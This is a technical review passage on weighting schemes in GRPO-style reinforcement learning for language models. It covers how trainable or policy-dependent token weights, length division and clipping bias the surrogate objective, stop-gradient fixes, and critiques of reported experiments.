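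An experiment in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lasting tilt towards successes speeds up the collapse of a policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on programming problems, kept the gradient from correct answers as it was, and scaled the gradient from wrong answers up or down. Entropy collapsed faster when they scaled it down. They attribute this to correct solutions resembling one another, so that reinforcing them narrows the policy. The expected gradient above can't explain the result, since the tilt only rescales that gradient. The cause is presumably something that calculation leaves out, such as the noise of small groups and updates on stale samples. Decugis and colleagues set the tilt by hand, but weights trained on the surrogate would drift towards it on their own.

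### λ-GRPO

*λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed choice between GRPO's and DAPO's averaging with a parameter λ and trains it on the surrogate along with the model.

For each group of G responses, the method first standardises the lengths. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group, then

z_i = (|o_i| − μ)/σ and h_i = 1 + z_i/9

The scaling factor 1/9 keeps nearly every h_i between 2/3 and 4/3. The method then raises h_i to the power λ and passes the results through a softmax, multiplied by G so that the weights sum to G:

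f_i = G·exp(h_i^λ) / Σ_j exp(h_j^λ)

The objective averages over all tokens, as DAPO does, but multiplies the clipped terms of response i by f_i. At λ = 0 every f_i is 1, so the averaging is the same as DAPO's. A positive λ favours long responses and a negative λ favours short ones. In the notation used earlier, w_i is f_i times the response's length divided by the group's mean length.

λ starts at 0. The software accumulates its gradient together with the policy's and updates it by plain gradient descent on the shared loss, with a learning rate of 0.1. Their appendix derives the gradient with respect to λ explicitly. Nothing separates the two objectives, so λ moves in whichever direction raises the surrogate.

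Consider one group with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, in which the two longest responses are correct. The advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The mean length is 250 and the population standard deviation is about 111.8, so the h_i are 0.851, 0.950, 1.050 and 1.149. With the policy held fixed and every ratio at 1, J is the sum of f_i·|o_i|·A_i divided by 1,000:

| λ | Weight f, 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens | J |
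|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 2.01 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 3.49 | 1.46 |
| very large | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.60 |

The slope of J at λ = 0 is about 0.10. As λ grows, all the weight shifts to the single longest response and J approaches 4·400/1,000 = 1.6. With λ fixed at 0, changing the policy could raise J only from 0.4 to 0.6, even with every token at the edge of its clipping range. Increasing λ can raise J by nearly 1.2 without changing any answers, about six times the gain available from changing the policy.

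Because the lengths and advantages are both standardised, the starting slope is roughly one ninth of the correlation between length and reward, plus a correction that is zero in this symmetric group. The correlation here is 0.89, which gives a slope of 0.099. The starting slope therefore measures whether longer answers are more often correct, and training λ then moves weight towards the lengths that are already succeeding.

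If every group were like this one, λ would rise by about 0.01 per update, so its final value would depend on the number of updates. Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained for 160 steps, which would take λ to about 1.6 at one update per step. Their batch of 1,024 divides into four mini-batches of 256, and with four updates per step λ would end near 7, where the longest response has ten times the weight of the shortest. Real groups would push λ in different directions, so the true drift was probably smaller. One shared parameter is also far more constrained than a separate weight for each sample, because it can exploit only the part of the covariance that varies consistently with length across the whole data set.

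### Did λ track something useful?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,523 mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | DAPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.9 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| 3 billion | 42.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| 7 billion | 51.8 | 51.9 | 53.5 |

The gains over GRPO are 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7 points. The gains over DAPO are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.6 points, and they are more informative because the baseline labelled DAPO is the same method with λ held at 0. On these numbers, a moving λ did at least as well as a fixed one.

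That shows that training a weight on the surrogate doesn't always ruin a run. It is weaker evidence that training λ caused the gains, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars. If the three methods were equally good and the runs independent, λ-GRPO would still come first at all three sizes about one time in 27. At both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, about half of the average gain over GRPO comes from a single benchmark of competition problems, AMC. Some other scores fell. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 with λ-GRPO, 77.2 with GRPO and 77.8 with DAPO, although a score based on one answer to each of 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

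Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that λ lets training adapt to the relationship between length and reward, and that this produces a better calibrated signal with less variance. The second half of their paper plots accuracy, entropy and response length during training. It never plots λ or gives its final value, so a reader can't tell whether λ rose, fell or hardly moved. They also don't measure the variance of the gradient.

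Results from another group make a fall in λ more plausible than a rise. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of averaging over tokens on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. Wrong responses were systematically longer than correct ones, so DAPO's averaging gave the wrong ones more weight, and the logged loss drifted far from zero. If Wang, Zhao and colleagues' runs had the same pattern, the surrogate would have pushed λ below zero. This is an inference, because the two groups used different models and data.

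A negative λ might well have been useful. Reverse the worked group so that the two shortest responses are correct. J now starts at −0.4, because the wrong answers have more tokens, and gradient ascent lowers λ. At about λ = −4.1 the weighted token counts of the correct and the wrong answers are equal and J is zero. Huang and colleagues aimed for a similar balance by design. They averaged over the tokens of correct and wrong responses separately and then combined the two averages according to the number of responses. On one of their data sets, Qwen3-1.7B finished with an average accuracy of 46.4% under this rule, against 43.5% under DAPO's averaging, a difference larger than any of λ-GRPO's gains. (On the same measure GRPO's averaging reached 46.1%, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B the ranking of the two older rules was often the reverse.)

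So λ may move in a sensible direction for part of its path, even while following a gradient that has no information about the return. But at the balanced point the slope of J is still about 0.09 in size, almost as steep as at the start, so λ keeps falling until the shortest correct answer has all the weight and J reaches +0.4. With the same settings, a short run could stop while the weights are still helpful, and a longer one could continue well past that point.

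The evidence from other measurements is weak and mixed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that their 3-billion-parameter model kept a higher entropy than DAPO's in the second half of training, whereas Decugis and colleagues saw the opposite when they tilted the weights towards successes. This counts somewhat against a strong hack, though the two teams used different tasks and models. Response lengths settled at 660 to 690 tokens under both λ-GRPO and DAPO, so λ may have stayed small. Length is a poor guide to benefit in any case. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's token-level loss consistently lengthened responses without necessarily making them more accurate.

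Wang, Zhao and colleagues do not report a run with λ fixed at the value that training had reached, which would have shown whether the gains depended on adapting λ during training. If that run did equally well, the benefit would come from a particular preference about length, which anyone could set by hand, and the adaptation would add nothing. They also do not report a run that moved λ against its gradient, which would have tested whether the direction mattered. They acknowledge that they tested only one family of models and few scaling factors. A few literature searches turned up no replication or published critique of λ-GRPO, though the searches may have missed one.

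### When a trained weight can hack the surrogate

The first requirement is that the optimiser can reach the weight through the surrogate's own value. Plenty of methods train weights without allowing this. In meta-gradient reinforcement learning, as *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes it, the model minimises an inner loss, and the settings of that loss minimise a separate outer loss. The outer loss depends on those settings only through their effect on the model. Applied to sample weights, with a single gradient step of size α on θ, the chain rule gives

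∂(outer objective)/∂w_i = (α/N)·∇(outer objective)·∇m_i

where both gradients on the right are with respect to θ, and the outer objective is something to maximise. A weight now rises if learning from its sample improves the outer objective, whether the sample was a success or a failure. In the example of the policy with two actions, the success and the failure push θ in the same direction by the same amount. Both weights receive the same gradient, and under a fixed sum neither moves. The surrogate's gradient, given the same two samples, moves all the weight to the success.

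*MetaOPD* (2026) uses this arrangement to weight tokens when a student language model learns from a teacher. It trains a weighting network using the student's loss on reference solutions, measured after a trial update, and then treats the weights as constants in the student's real update. The protection depends on the quality of the outer objective. In much of the reinforcement learning literature, the outer loss has the same components as the inner one and may even reuse the same data, so a change in the policy can still exploit errors in the outer loss.

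The weight must also be able to covary with the advantage, at least where the total weight is fixed. A single weight shared by a whole GRPO group can't do this at first. Under GRPO's own averaging, the group's terms sum to zero when the ratios are 1, so the gradient on the shared weight is zero. The incentive returns once the policy moves. In the two-sample case, ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 give an average term of 0.2, and a trainer that divides weight between prompts would start shifting it toward the prompts on which the policy had already moved furthest. Under DAPO's averaging, the gradient is nonzero from the start whenever correct and wrong answers differ in average length.

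Bounds and penalties on the weights determine how much J can gain this way. The softmax in λ-GRPO keeps J below 1.6 in the worked group, which still allows a fourfold rise. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020), a meta-gradient method, sets a tighter bound by passing each trainable loss coefficient through a sigmoid, so that it can't exceed its counterpart in the outer loss. Without a bound, J is linear in w, and increasing the weight on any sample with a positive term can raise J indefinitely.

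A penalty instead lowers the objective as a weight moves away from 1. If the objective for each sample becomes w_i·m_i − (c/2)(w_i − 1)², the best weight is 1 + m_i/c. In the two-sample case with c = 2, the weights stop at 1.5 and 0.5, and the surrogate part of the objective rises to 0.5 instead of 1, which halves the spurious gain.

Supervised learning has used penalties of this kind for years. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method by Kendall and colleagues that divides each task's squared error by 2σ² and adds log σ. The added term stops the optimiser from shrinking the loss by raising σ forever, and the loss is then lowest when σ² equals the squared error. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds a similar logarithm when it trains weights on groups of prompts jointly with a language model's policy, because the weights could otherwise settle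 on a trivial solution such as zero.

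## Weights computed from the policy's own output

Many auxiliary weights have no parameters of their own. The trainer computes them from the policy's output, using quantities such as its confidence in a token, the entropy of its probabilities or the length of its answer. No optimiser adjusts these weights directly, but they depend on the policy's parameters θ, so every update to the policy also changes them.

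Confidence and entropy vary smoothly with θ, so a gradient can pass through them and train the policy to change its own loss weights. Length is a count taken from finished text, so no gradient passes through it, but a length-based weight can still distort what the policy learns.

### The leak term

When a weight w depends on θ, the product rule splits the gradient of a sample's weighted term in two. With m again standing for the clipped term,

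∇(w·m) = w·∇m + m·∇w

The first part is the policy update that the designer intended, scaled by the weight. The second part is an unintended update that raises the weight when m is positive and lowers it when m is negative.

In an invented one-token example, the policy chooses between two tokens and gives the sampled one a probability p = σ(θ) = 0.8. At the start of an update, r is 1 and m equals A. With respect to θ, the gradient of log p is 1 − p = 0.2, and the gradient of p is p(1 − p) = 0.16. One possible weight, w = p, gives more weight to tokens the policy is confident about, and another, w = 1 − p, gives more to those it is uncertain about.

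| Weight | Advantage | Intended part, w·∇m | Leak, m·∇w | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | +1 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
| p = 0.8 | −1 | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| 1 − p = 0.2 | +1 | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.12 |
| 1 − p = 0.2 | −1 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.12 |

A positive total makes the token more likely. With w = p, the leak has the same sign and size as the intended part, so it doubles the step until the clip takes effect. After that, the intended part is zero but the leak remains. Suppose the old probability was 0.5, ε is 0.2 and A is +1. Once p reaches 0.6, the clipped term stays at 1.2, but the weighted term is 1.2·p, which rises from 0.72 to 1.2 as p goes to 1, so the leak keeps pushing p towards 1. With A = −1, the clipped term is flat below p = 0.4, and the leak keeps pushing p towards 0. A confidence weight therefore removes the limit that clipping sets. As in the two-prompt example,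 this does harm when the estimated advantage is wrong.

With w = 1 − p, the total gradient has the wrong sign at p = 0.8. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for a good token, the ratio falls to 0.625, but the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the weighted term rises from 0.2 to 0.31. If p rises from 0.8 to 1 for a bad token, the term rises from −0.2 to 0. In both cases the surrogate rises and the return falls, even though no separate weight is being trained.

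Averaging over many samples weakens this effect. If the advantages are exact and the token with probability 0.8 has an advantage of +1, the other token's must be −4, because advantages average to zero. The expected gradient on θ is then +0.54 without the leak and +0.29 with it, so in this example the leak slows learning by nearly half but doesn't reverse it.

GRPO's advantages are not exact in this sense, because every token in a response receives the same one. The effect is clearest with entropy weights, since all the tokens that the policy could choose at a given position share the same entropy H. When r = 1, the expected leak at that position is therefore ∇H times the average advantage there, which would be zero if the advantages were exact. Under GRPO, the average is positive wherever the text so far makes a correct answer more likely than usual. The leak therefore makes the policy less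 certain where its answers are on course to succeed and more certain where they are going wrong, regardless of which token is better.

### What stop-gradient does

Stop-gradient, which programmers also call detaching, removes the leak. Training software keeps a record of each calculation so that it can differentiate backwards through it. The software first runs the policy on the sampled text and computes the weight, say 0.2. Stop-gradient then copies the number 0.2 without the record of where it came from. The trainer multiplies the clipped term by this copy, and when the software differentiates the product, it finds a constant times m:

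∇(sg(w)·m) = w·∇m

where sg stands for stop-gradient. For the good token with w = 1 − p, the total goes back from −0.12 to +0.04. After the update, the software computes a new weight from the new policy and copies that one. The weight therefore still follows the policy, but the gradient no longer includes its response. A trainer can get the same protection by computing weights from the probabilities it stored when the old policy generated the text, since those are already constants.

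Detaching the weight does not change the value of the surrogate. If the policy grows more confident, a confidence weight still rises, and so does the logged objective on successful samples. Detaching therefore doesn't protect a procedure that compares surrogate values instead of following gradients. TRPO, for example, tries steps of different sizes and accepts one only if the surrogate improves. Even a correctly detached weight affects how much each token counts in the update, which can bias the policy.

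### GRPO-SG

In *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025) apply a stop-gradient to their token weights to keep the model from "gaming the weights". Their method, GRPO-SG, gives more weight to tokens about which the policy is confident, because unlikely tokens tend to produce the largest gradients. They argue from a generalization bound that smaller gradients should help training carry over to new problems.

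The weight depends on the sampled token's logit h, the raw score that a softmax turns into a probability:

w = clip( 2·[σ(sg(h)/τ) − 0.25], 0.9, 1.4 ), with τ = 9

A logit of about 10 gives a weight of 1. The stop-gradient is especially important when the weight is computed from logits, because adding the same positive number to every logit at a position raises h, and therefore w, without changing any of the probabilities. Without the stop-gradient, the model could raise the surrogate on successful responses in this way. Experiments would be needed to show how far a real network would move in that direction.

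Le and colleagues report no run without the stop-gradient, so they don't show whether the policy would game the weights. Their one experiment that reverses the weighting replaces w with 2 − w, so that uncertain tokens count more, and it performed about as well as ordinary GRPO. The risk of gaming therefore follows from the algebra, but has not been observed in GRPO-SG. The paper's theory doesn't settle the question either, because it derives an objective in which the weight depends on θ, then treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient.

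The detached method outperformed GRPO in the paper's tests. On logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, average accuracy rose from 0.42 with GRPO to 0.63 with GRPO-SG for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and from 0.75 to 0.91 for a 7-billion-parameter one. On five mathematics benchmarks, the gain was 2.4 points with one training set and 1.1 with another. These are single figures without error bars.

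It is less clear that favouring confident tokens caused all of the gain. GRPO-SG puts the weight inside the clip, so the clip acts on w·r instead of r. With the paper's clipping range of 0.8 to 1.24, a token with a positive advantage and a weight above 1.24 is already past the upper edge when the update begins and contributes no gradient. By the formula, the weight exceeds 1.24 when the logit is above about 17, so the most confident tokens in correct answers may drop out of training instead of counting more.

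The paper's own tests of τ suggest the same conclusion. With τ = 20, a typical logit of around 10 gives a weight at the floor of 0.9, so most tokens should have the same weight. The smaller model still averaged 0.55 accuracy on the puzzles, compared with 0.42 for GRPO. A uniform weight of 0.9 widens the upper side of the clipping range, from 1.24 to about 1.38, and narrows the lower side, from 0.8 to about 0.89. That shift could account for part of the improvement. The higher score of 0.63 at τ = 9 suggests that differences between weights also matter.

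Some token weights need no stop-gradient. One baseline in these tests, the 80/20 rule, updates the policy only on the tokens with the highest entropy. Each weight is then 0 or 1, and a small change in θ leaves almost all of them unchanged, so the weights contribute no gradient. The 80/20 rule scored 0.50 on the same puzzles.

### The same weights with and without detaching

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, did run both versions, although they were training a grader of reasoning and not a policy. Their model reads a solution step by step and predicts, after each step t, the probability p_t that the solution so far contains an error. The training data say only whether the final answer was wrong. To compare the predictions with that single label, the method combines them into a weighted average:

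P = Σ_t w_t·p_t, with w_t proportional to exp(p_t/α)

The weights come from the model's own predictions, so the steps that look most suspicious count most. The constant α sets how strongly. Differentiating P with respect to one prediction gives

∂P/∂p_i = w_i + w_i·(p_i − P)/α

Detaching the weights leaves only the first term. The second term is the leak, which is positive for predictions above the weighted average and negative for those below it.

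Suppose a wrong solution has two steps, with predictions of 0.6 and 0.2, and α is 0.2. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and P is 0.55. Training should raise P, because the answer is wrong. With detached weights, it raises both predictions. If the gradient leaks through the weights, the derivative of P is 1.09 for the first prediction and −0.09 for the second, so training lowers the second. It should raise it, because the second prediction covers the whole solution, which certainly contains an error. Jia and colleagues describe this as an early and possibly mistaken assignment of blame reinforcing itself. Under the formula, the problem gets worse as α gets smaller.

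Both versions were trained on the same 30,000 solutions with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then tested on finding the first error in a solution. They were scored by F1, which here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Detaching raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3, with gains of 0.2 to 3.1 points on all four parts of the test.

The size of this gain is uncertain because each version was run only once. Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. When the researchers replaced 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still labeled "correct", the average scores were 62.4, 62.4, 62.8 and 62.0. On one part of the test, the four scores ranged from 72.8 to 76.4 in no clear order. The gain from detaching is larger than the variation in the average but no larger than the variation on that part.

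Jia and colleagues also note that detaching changes neither the value of the loss nor the solution that minimises it. This is not a problem in their setting, because they prove that the minimising solution labels every step correctly under mild conditions and with a small enough α. But a policy that scores well on a weighted PPO surrogate may be a bad one, as in the example with w = 1 − p, and detaching helps only by keeping the gradient from leading to such a policy.

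### Freezing the weights before training

*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem more completely by computing the weights once, before training starts. It modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a clipped objective or a reward model. Ordinary DPO makes every token of the rejected response less likely, including correct calculations that the preferred response also needs.

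GAW-PO measures this conflict token by token. It uses a copy of the starting model to compare the gradient that would make a rejected token more likely with the gradient that would make preferred responses more likely. When the two point the same way, penalising the token would damage useful behaviour, so the token gets a smaller weight. The weights range from about 0.27 to 0.73, whereas ordinary DPO gives every token a weight of 1.

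Because the weights stay fixed, the policy can't change them through gradients or the gradual drift that continues under stop-gradient. However, they still describe the starting model after training has changed what is easy or hard for it. Dutulescu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.97 points over DPO across 11 benchmarks. That comparison supports the weighting rule but doesn't show whether freezing the weights made any difference.

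### When log-probabilities accumulate

A policy's log-probabilities can also destabilise training when they enter the ratio several times over. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, a different method from λ-GRPO, wanted later tokens to pass credit back to earlier ones. They replaced each token's ratio with an accumulated one:

exp( Σ_l (γλ)^l · [log π_θ − log π_old for the token l places earlier] )

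With λ = 0, only the current token counts and the method reduces to GRPO. In the reported experiments, λ = 0.99 worked best. With that value and a discount γ of 1, the factors add up to as much as 100 over a long response. Raising every token's probability by less than 0.2% is then enough to push the accumulated ratio past 1.2. Each token's log-probability also receives gradients from all later terms.

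Parthasarathi and colleagues found that negative advantages were destructive, so they replaced large negative values with −0.1. They acknowledge that training was still less stable than with GRPO, and that the KL divergence from the starting model became orders of magnitude larger with this limit. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks still rose for all four models they trained, for instance from 42.9% to 45.1% for the largest.

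The factors (γλ)^l depend only on a token's position, so there is no leak term, and the instability isn't evidence about one. The instability does show how sensitive training can be when the same log-probability enters the objective through more than one path. The researchers also tried multiplying each token's ordinary GRPO term by a weight computed from its position. This gave similar average rewards during training, so the benefit may not require accumulating log-probabilities.

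### Dividing by length

GRPO divides the sum of a response's token terms by the number of tokens. At the start of an update, each token in a wrong answer with A = −1 contributes −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Both answers add −1 to the surrogate's value before GRPO averages over the group, so they seem to count equally.

GRPO gives responses of different lengths unequal weight in the gradient. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the true policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the gradient of this sum. GRPO then divides by the response's length. If an update lowers the log-probability of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 by 1, its term in the objective rises by about 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens but by only about 0.001 when it has 1,000. Training therefore pushes ten times harder against the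 short wrong answer than the long one, and the same ratio favours short correct answers over long ones.

Applying stop-gradient to GRPO's length weight would change nothing, because the length of a finished text is already a constant. The weight still affects what the policy learns, because the policy influences which lengths are sampled. With the advantages A held fixed, GRPO's expected gradient at r = 1 is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of A divided by length. That reward penalizes a failed response less when the response is longer.

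This can make a wrong answer more likely, as a hypothetical example shows. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt, each with a probability of one third and its own adjustable score. The correct answer has 300 tokens, and the two wrong ones have 100 and 1,000. The table gives the change in each score after one gradient step. Only the relative sizes within a column matter.

| Answer | Advantage | Change without dividing by length | Change with GRPO's division |
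|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | +1.41 | +0.47 | +1.91 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.71 | −0.24 | −2.02 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.71 | −0.24 | +0.10 |

Without the division, both wrong answers become less likely and the average length falls. With it, the policy moves probability away from the short wrong answer, and some of that probability goes to the long one, which becomes slightly more likely, so the average length rises. The correct answer becomes more likely in either case, so the return still improves, but with the division, part of the update makes failures longer on average.

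Dividing by length does not necessarily make responses longer overall. If correctness is independent of length on a given prompt, the pressure towards short correct answers and the pressure towards long wrong ones cancel on average, whatever the success rate. The remaining effect is to make wrong answers longer relative to correct ones, which can happen only if the policy can adjust the rest of an answer once it has started to go wrong, for example by rambling after a mistake.

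### Does GRPO lengthen wrong answers in practice?

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) drew attention to this bias in a study of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek had made that model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples. The model's responses grew longer as its reasoning improved. The paper argues that the optimiser may be responsible for some of this growth, especially in incorrect responses. Many readers had assumed that the model was learning to think for longer.

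Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by the same constant for every response instead of by the response's length. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, which had been changing how much each prompt counted. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO uses tokens more efficiently and maintains reasoning performance. If so, the bias mainly wastes computation and does little damage to accuracy. But because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions, comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

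DAPO divides every token's loss by the total number of tokens in its group, which also removes nearly all of the length bias within a group. Longer responses count for more in the surrogate's value, but this weighting is what makes each response's gradient a sum over its tokens that isn't divided by the response's own length. Prompts with long answers still count for less than other prompts because their token totals are larger.

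Neither GRPO's nor DAPO's averaging rule consistently gave higher accuracy in the λ-GRPO experiments or in Huang and colleagues' runs. The longer wrong responses that Huang and colleagues saw fit the bias, but harder problems could also cause both longer answers and more mistakes.

The study of parametric tuning found that responses grew longer under DAPO's token-level loss. If dividing by length were the main reason for long answers, removing the division should have made them shorter. The finding doesn't rule out the bias, because the division also favours short correct answers, and without it that pressure is gone too.

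Such comparisons can also mislead because papers define GRPO differently. Le and colleagues write its objective with one divisor for the whole group, as DAPO does, so by that formula their baseline mostly lacks the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues criticise. A cleaner experiment would change only the length divisor and track the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately on the same prompts. λ-GRPO can't serve as that experiment because it learns its length preference by optimising the surrogate itself.

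## Fixed weights and clipping as a lasting bias

GRPO's division by length is one example of a fixed rule that biases every update in the same direction. Dong and colleagues' account of objective-level hacking covers such biases in general. They argue that systematic differences between token weights add an unintended term to the objective, which can eventually cause the model to collapse during a long training run.

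To save time, developers usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron. Both programs load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. In some runs, this training-inference discrepancy keeps growing, and the model's performance deteriorates along with it. The growth needed explaining because the discrepancy looks like a fixed property of the software, and the generator receives fresh parameters at every step.

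### The spurious term

Write X for a token's term in the intended objective and w for its weight. Since w = 1 + (w − 1),

average of w·X = average of X + average of (w − 1)·X

The optimiser raises the average of w·X, which is the sum of the intended objective, the average of X, and a spurious term, the average of (w − 1)·X. As with trained weights, the spurious term equals the covariance of w and X when the weights average 1. If the weights are also independent of X, this covariance is zero. The same algebra holds for gradients, with ∇X in place of X, as long as the trainer treats the weights as constants.

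An invented example shows what a correlated weight does. At one position in a response, the policy chooses between a common token with probability 0.92 and a rare one with probability 0.08, and the choice has no effect on whether the answer turns out right. Both tokens therefore have the same advantage A, say +1 if the answer is on course to succeed and −1 if it is on course to fail. Without weights the expected gradient is zero, as it should be. With a weight δ on the rare token and 1 on the common one, the expected gradient on the rare token's logit is

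0.08 × (δ − average weight) × A = 0.0736 × (δ − 1) × A

| Weight δ on the rare token | Gradient when A = +1 | Gradient when A = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.074 | +0.074 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | +0.015 | −0.015 |
| 2 | +0.074 | −0.074 |
| 3 | +0.147 | −0.147 |
| Random, averaging 1 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

With δ = 2, the rare token becomes more likely wherever the answer is going well, for reasons unrelated to the reward. The next batch produces the same push, because the weight follows the same rule. Random weights also disturb each update, but in a different direction every time. Over 400 updates, pushes in the same direction add up to 400 times a single push, while random pushes of the same size typically add up to about 20 times a single push.

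### The discrepancy and the clip as weights

Let p be the trainer's probability for a token and q the generator's. The generator produces the samples, so a plain average of a quantity X over them is an average under q, while the objective assumes an average under p. Averaging under q is equivalent to averaging under p with an unintended weight of q/p on each token. Under p, this weight averages exactly 1, because the sum of p·(q/p) is the sum of q, which is 1. The bias in the average of X is therefore the covariance of X and q/p under p. Dong and colleagues treat this result as approximate, partly because GRPO computes each advantage from a whole group of responses.

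Suppose the generator gives the rare token a probability of 0.10 instead of 0.08. The token's weight is then 1.25, and the expected gradient on its logit is (q − p)·A. When A is +1, this gradient is +0.02, which moves the trainer towards the generator.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this part of the gradient "drift". They illustrate it with a task in which every response earns +1. There is nothing to learn, but the expected gradient is zero only if the generator and the trainer assign the same probabilities. Subtracting the group's mean reward shrinks the drift without removing it, because the average advantage at a single position is usually not zero. The generator is a distorted copy of the trainer, so it moves as the trainer does. If it always overstates the rare token's probability by a quarter, it gives the token 0.125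 by the time the trainer has reached 0.10. If the generator stayed fixed, the drift would be harmless, since the trainer would come to match it.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS) removes most of this weight by multiplying each token's term by min(p/q, C). The factor p/q cancels q/p, and the cap C stops a few tokens from dominating the update. Some of the bias remains for tokens where p/q exceeds C.

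Dong and colleagues interpret clipping as a weight too, equal to 0 when a token's ratio is outside the clipping range and 1 otherwise. But PPO's minimum keeps the gradient for ratios outside the range when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, and a clipped token still adds a constant to the objective's value. With those corrections, the decomposition applies to PPO's gradient, and the weights depend on probability. A token whose probability is above 0.83 can't reach a ratio of 1.2, so the upper edge affects only less probable tokens. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on each batch, so this bias starts with the second update.

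### Experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model

Dong and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. The researchers trained the model on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of mathematics problems, and validated it on AIME 2024, a competition exam. In each step, the model generated 16 responses of at most about 8,000 tokens to each of 128 problems, and then they updated its parameters four times. They measured the discrepancy as the standard deviation of p/q over all tokens in a step, with the same parameters in both programs.

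Under ordinary token-level clipping with ε = 0.2, the discrepancy rose 88%, from 1.418 × 10⁻² to 2.664 × 10⁻². Adding TIS markedly slowed this growth, slowed the fall in entropy, and improved validation accuracy. Since TIS leaves both programs as they are and changes only the weights in the objective, this is good evidence that biased weights caused part of the growth. The discrepancy still grew with TIS, so biased weights were probably not the only cause.

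The next test kept the lower edge of the clipping range at 0.8 and compared upper edges of 1.2, 1.24 and 1.28. Tighter clipping made the discrepancy grow faster. After 400 updates, training clipped about 0.35% of tokens with the upper edge at 1.2, 0.28% at 1.24 and 0.13% at 1.28.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios, and clips either all the tokens in a response or none of them. Averaging over thousands of tokens keeps this ratio very close to 1, which is why Dong and colleagues could use a range as narrow as 0.9997 to 1.0004. The discrepancy did not grow abnormally under GSPO, even though the clipped fraction was many times higher than under token-level clipping, at 15.3% near the start and 8.5% after 400 updates.

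The amount of clipping therefore can't be what matters. Dong and colleagues conclude that weights do harm when they differ between tokens of the same response. Their conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from the decomposition, which applies equally to weights on whole responses. If GSPO clips successful responses more often than failed ones, it also adds a spurious term.

### Adding the bias on purpose

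Because GSPO was stable, Dong and colleagues could use it as a baseline and deliberately add a bias. They multiplied the terms of all tokens with a probability below 0.1 by a weight of 1.2, 2 or 3 and left every other weight at 1. The abnormal growth came back in all three runs and was faster with larger weights. Validation accuracy fell and did not recover. Entropy rose sharply, whereas it had fallen in the runs with token-level clipping.

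Giving the unlikely tokens a weight of 0, which removes them from training, also made the discrepancy grow. Random weights, drawn independently for each token from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, did not make it grow, and it behaved much as it did under plain GSPO. Dong and colleagues take this as proof that the growth comes from lasting bias rather than extra variance.

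They repeated some of the experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Token-level clipping again increased the discrepancy, TIS and sequence-level clipping reduced the growth, and a weight of 3 on unlikely tokens restored the growth and lowered performance. But the changes were small. Over the updates in which the larger model's discrepancy rose by 88%, the dense model's rose by about 2%, from 1.059 × 10⁻² to 1.081 × 10⁻². The dense model also trained on a different data set and had already learned from worked reasoning examples, so the difference can't be attributed to architecture alone.

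### How much these experiments prove

Injecting weights and applying TIS are both controlled interventions, so they support a causal claim, though Dong and colleagues report no repeated seeds for their training runs. In the runs with injected weights, only the weights differ from the baseline, larger weights have a larger effect, and random weights serve as a control.

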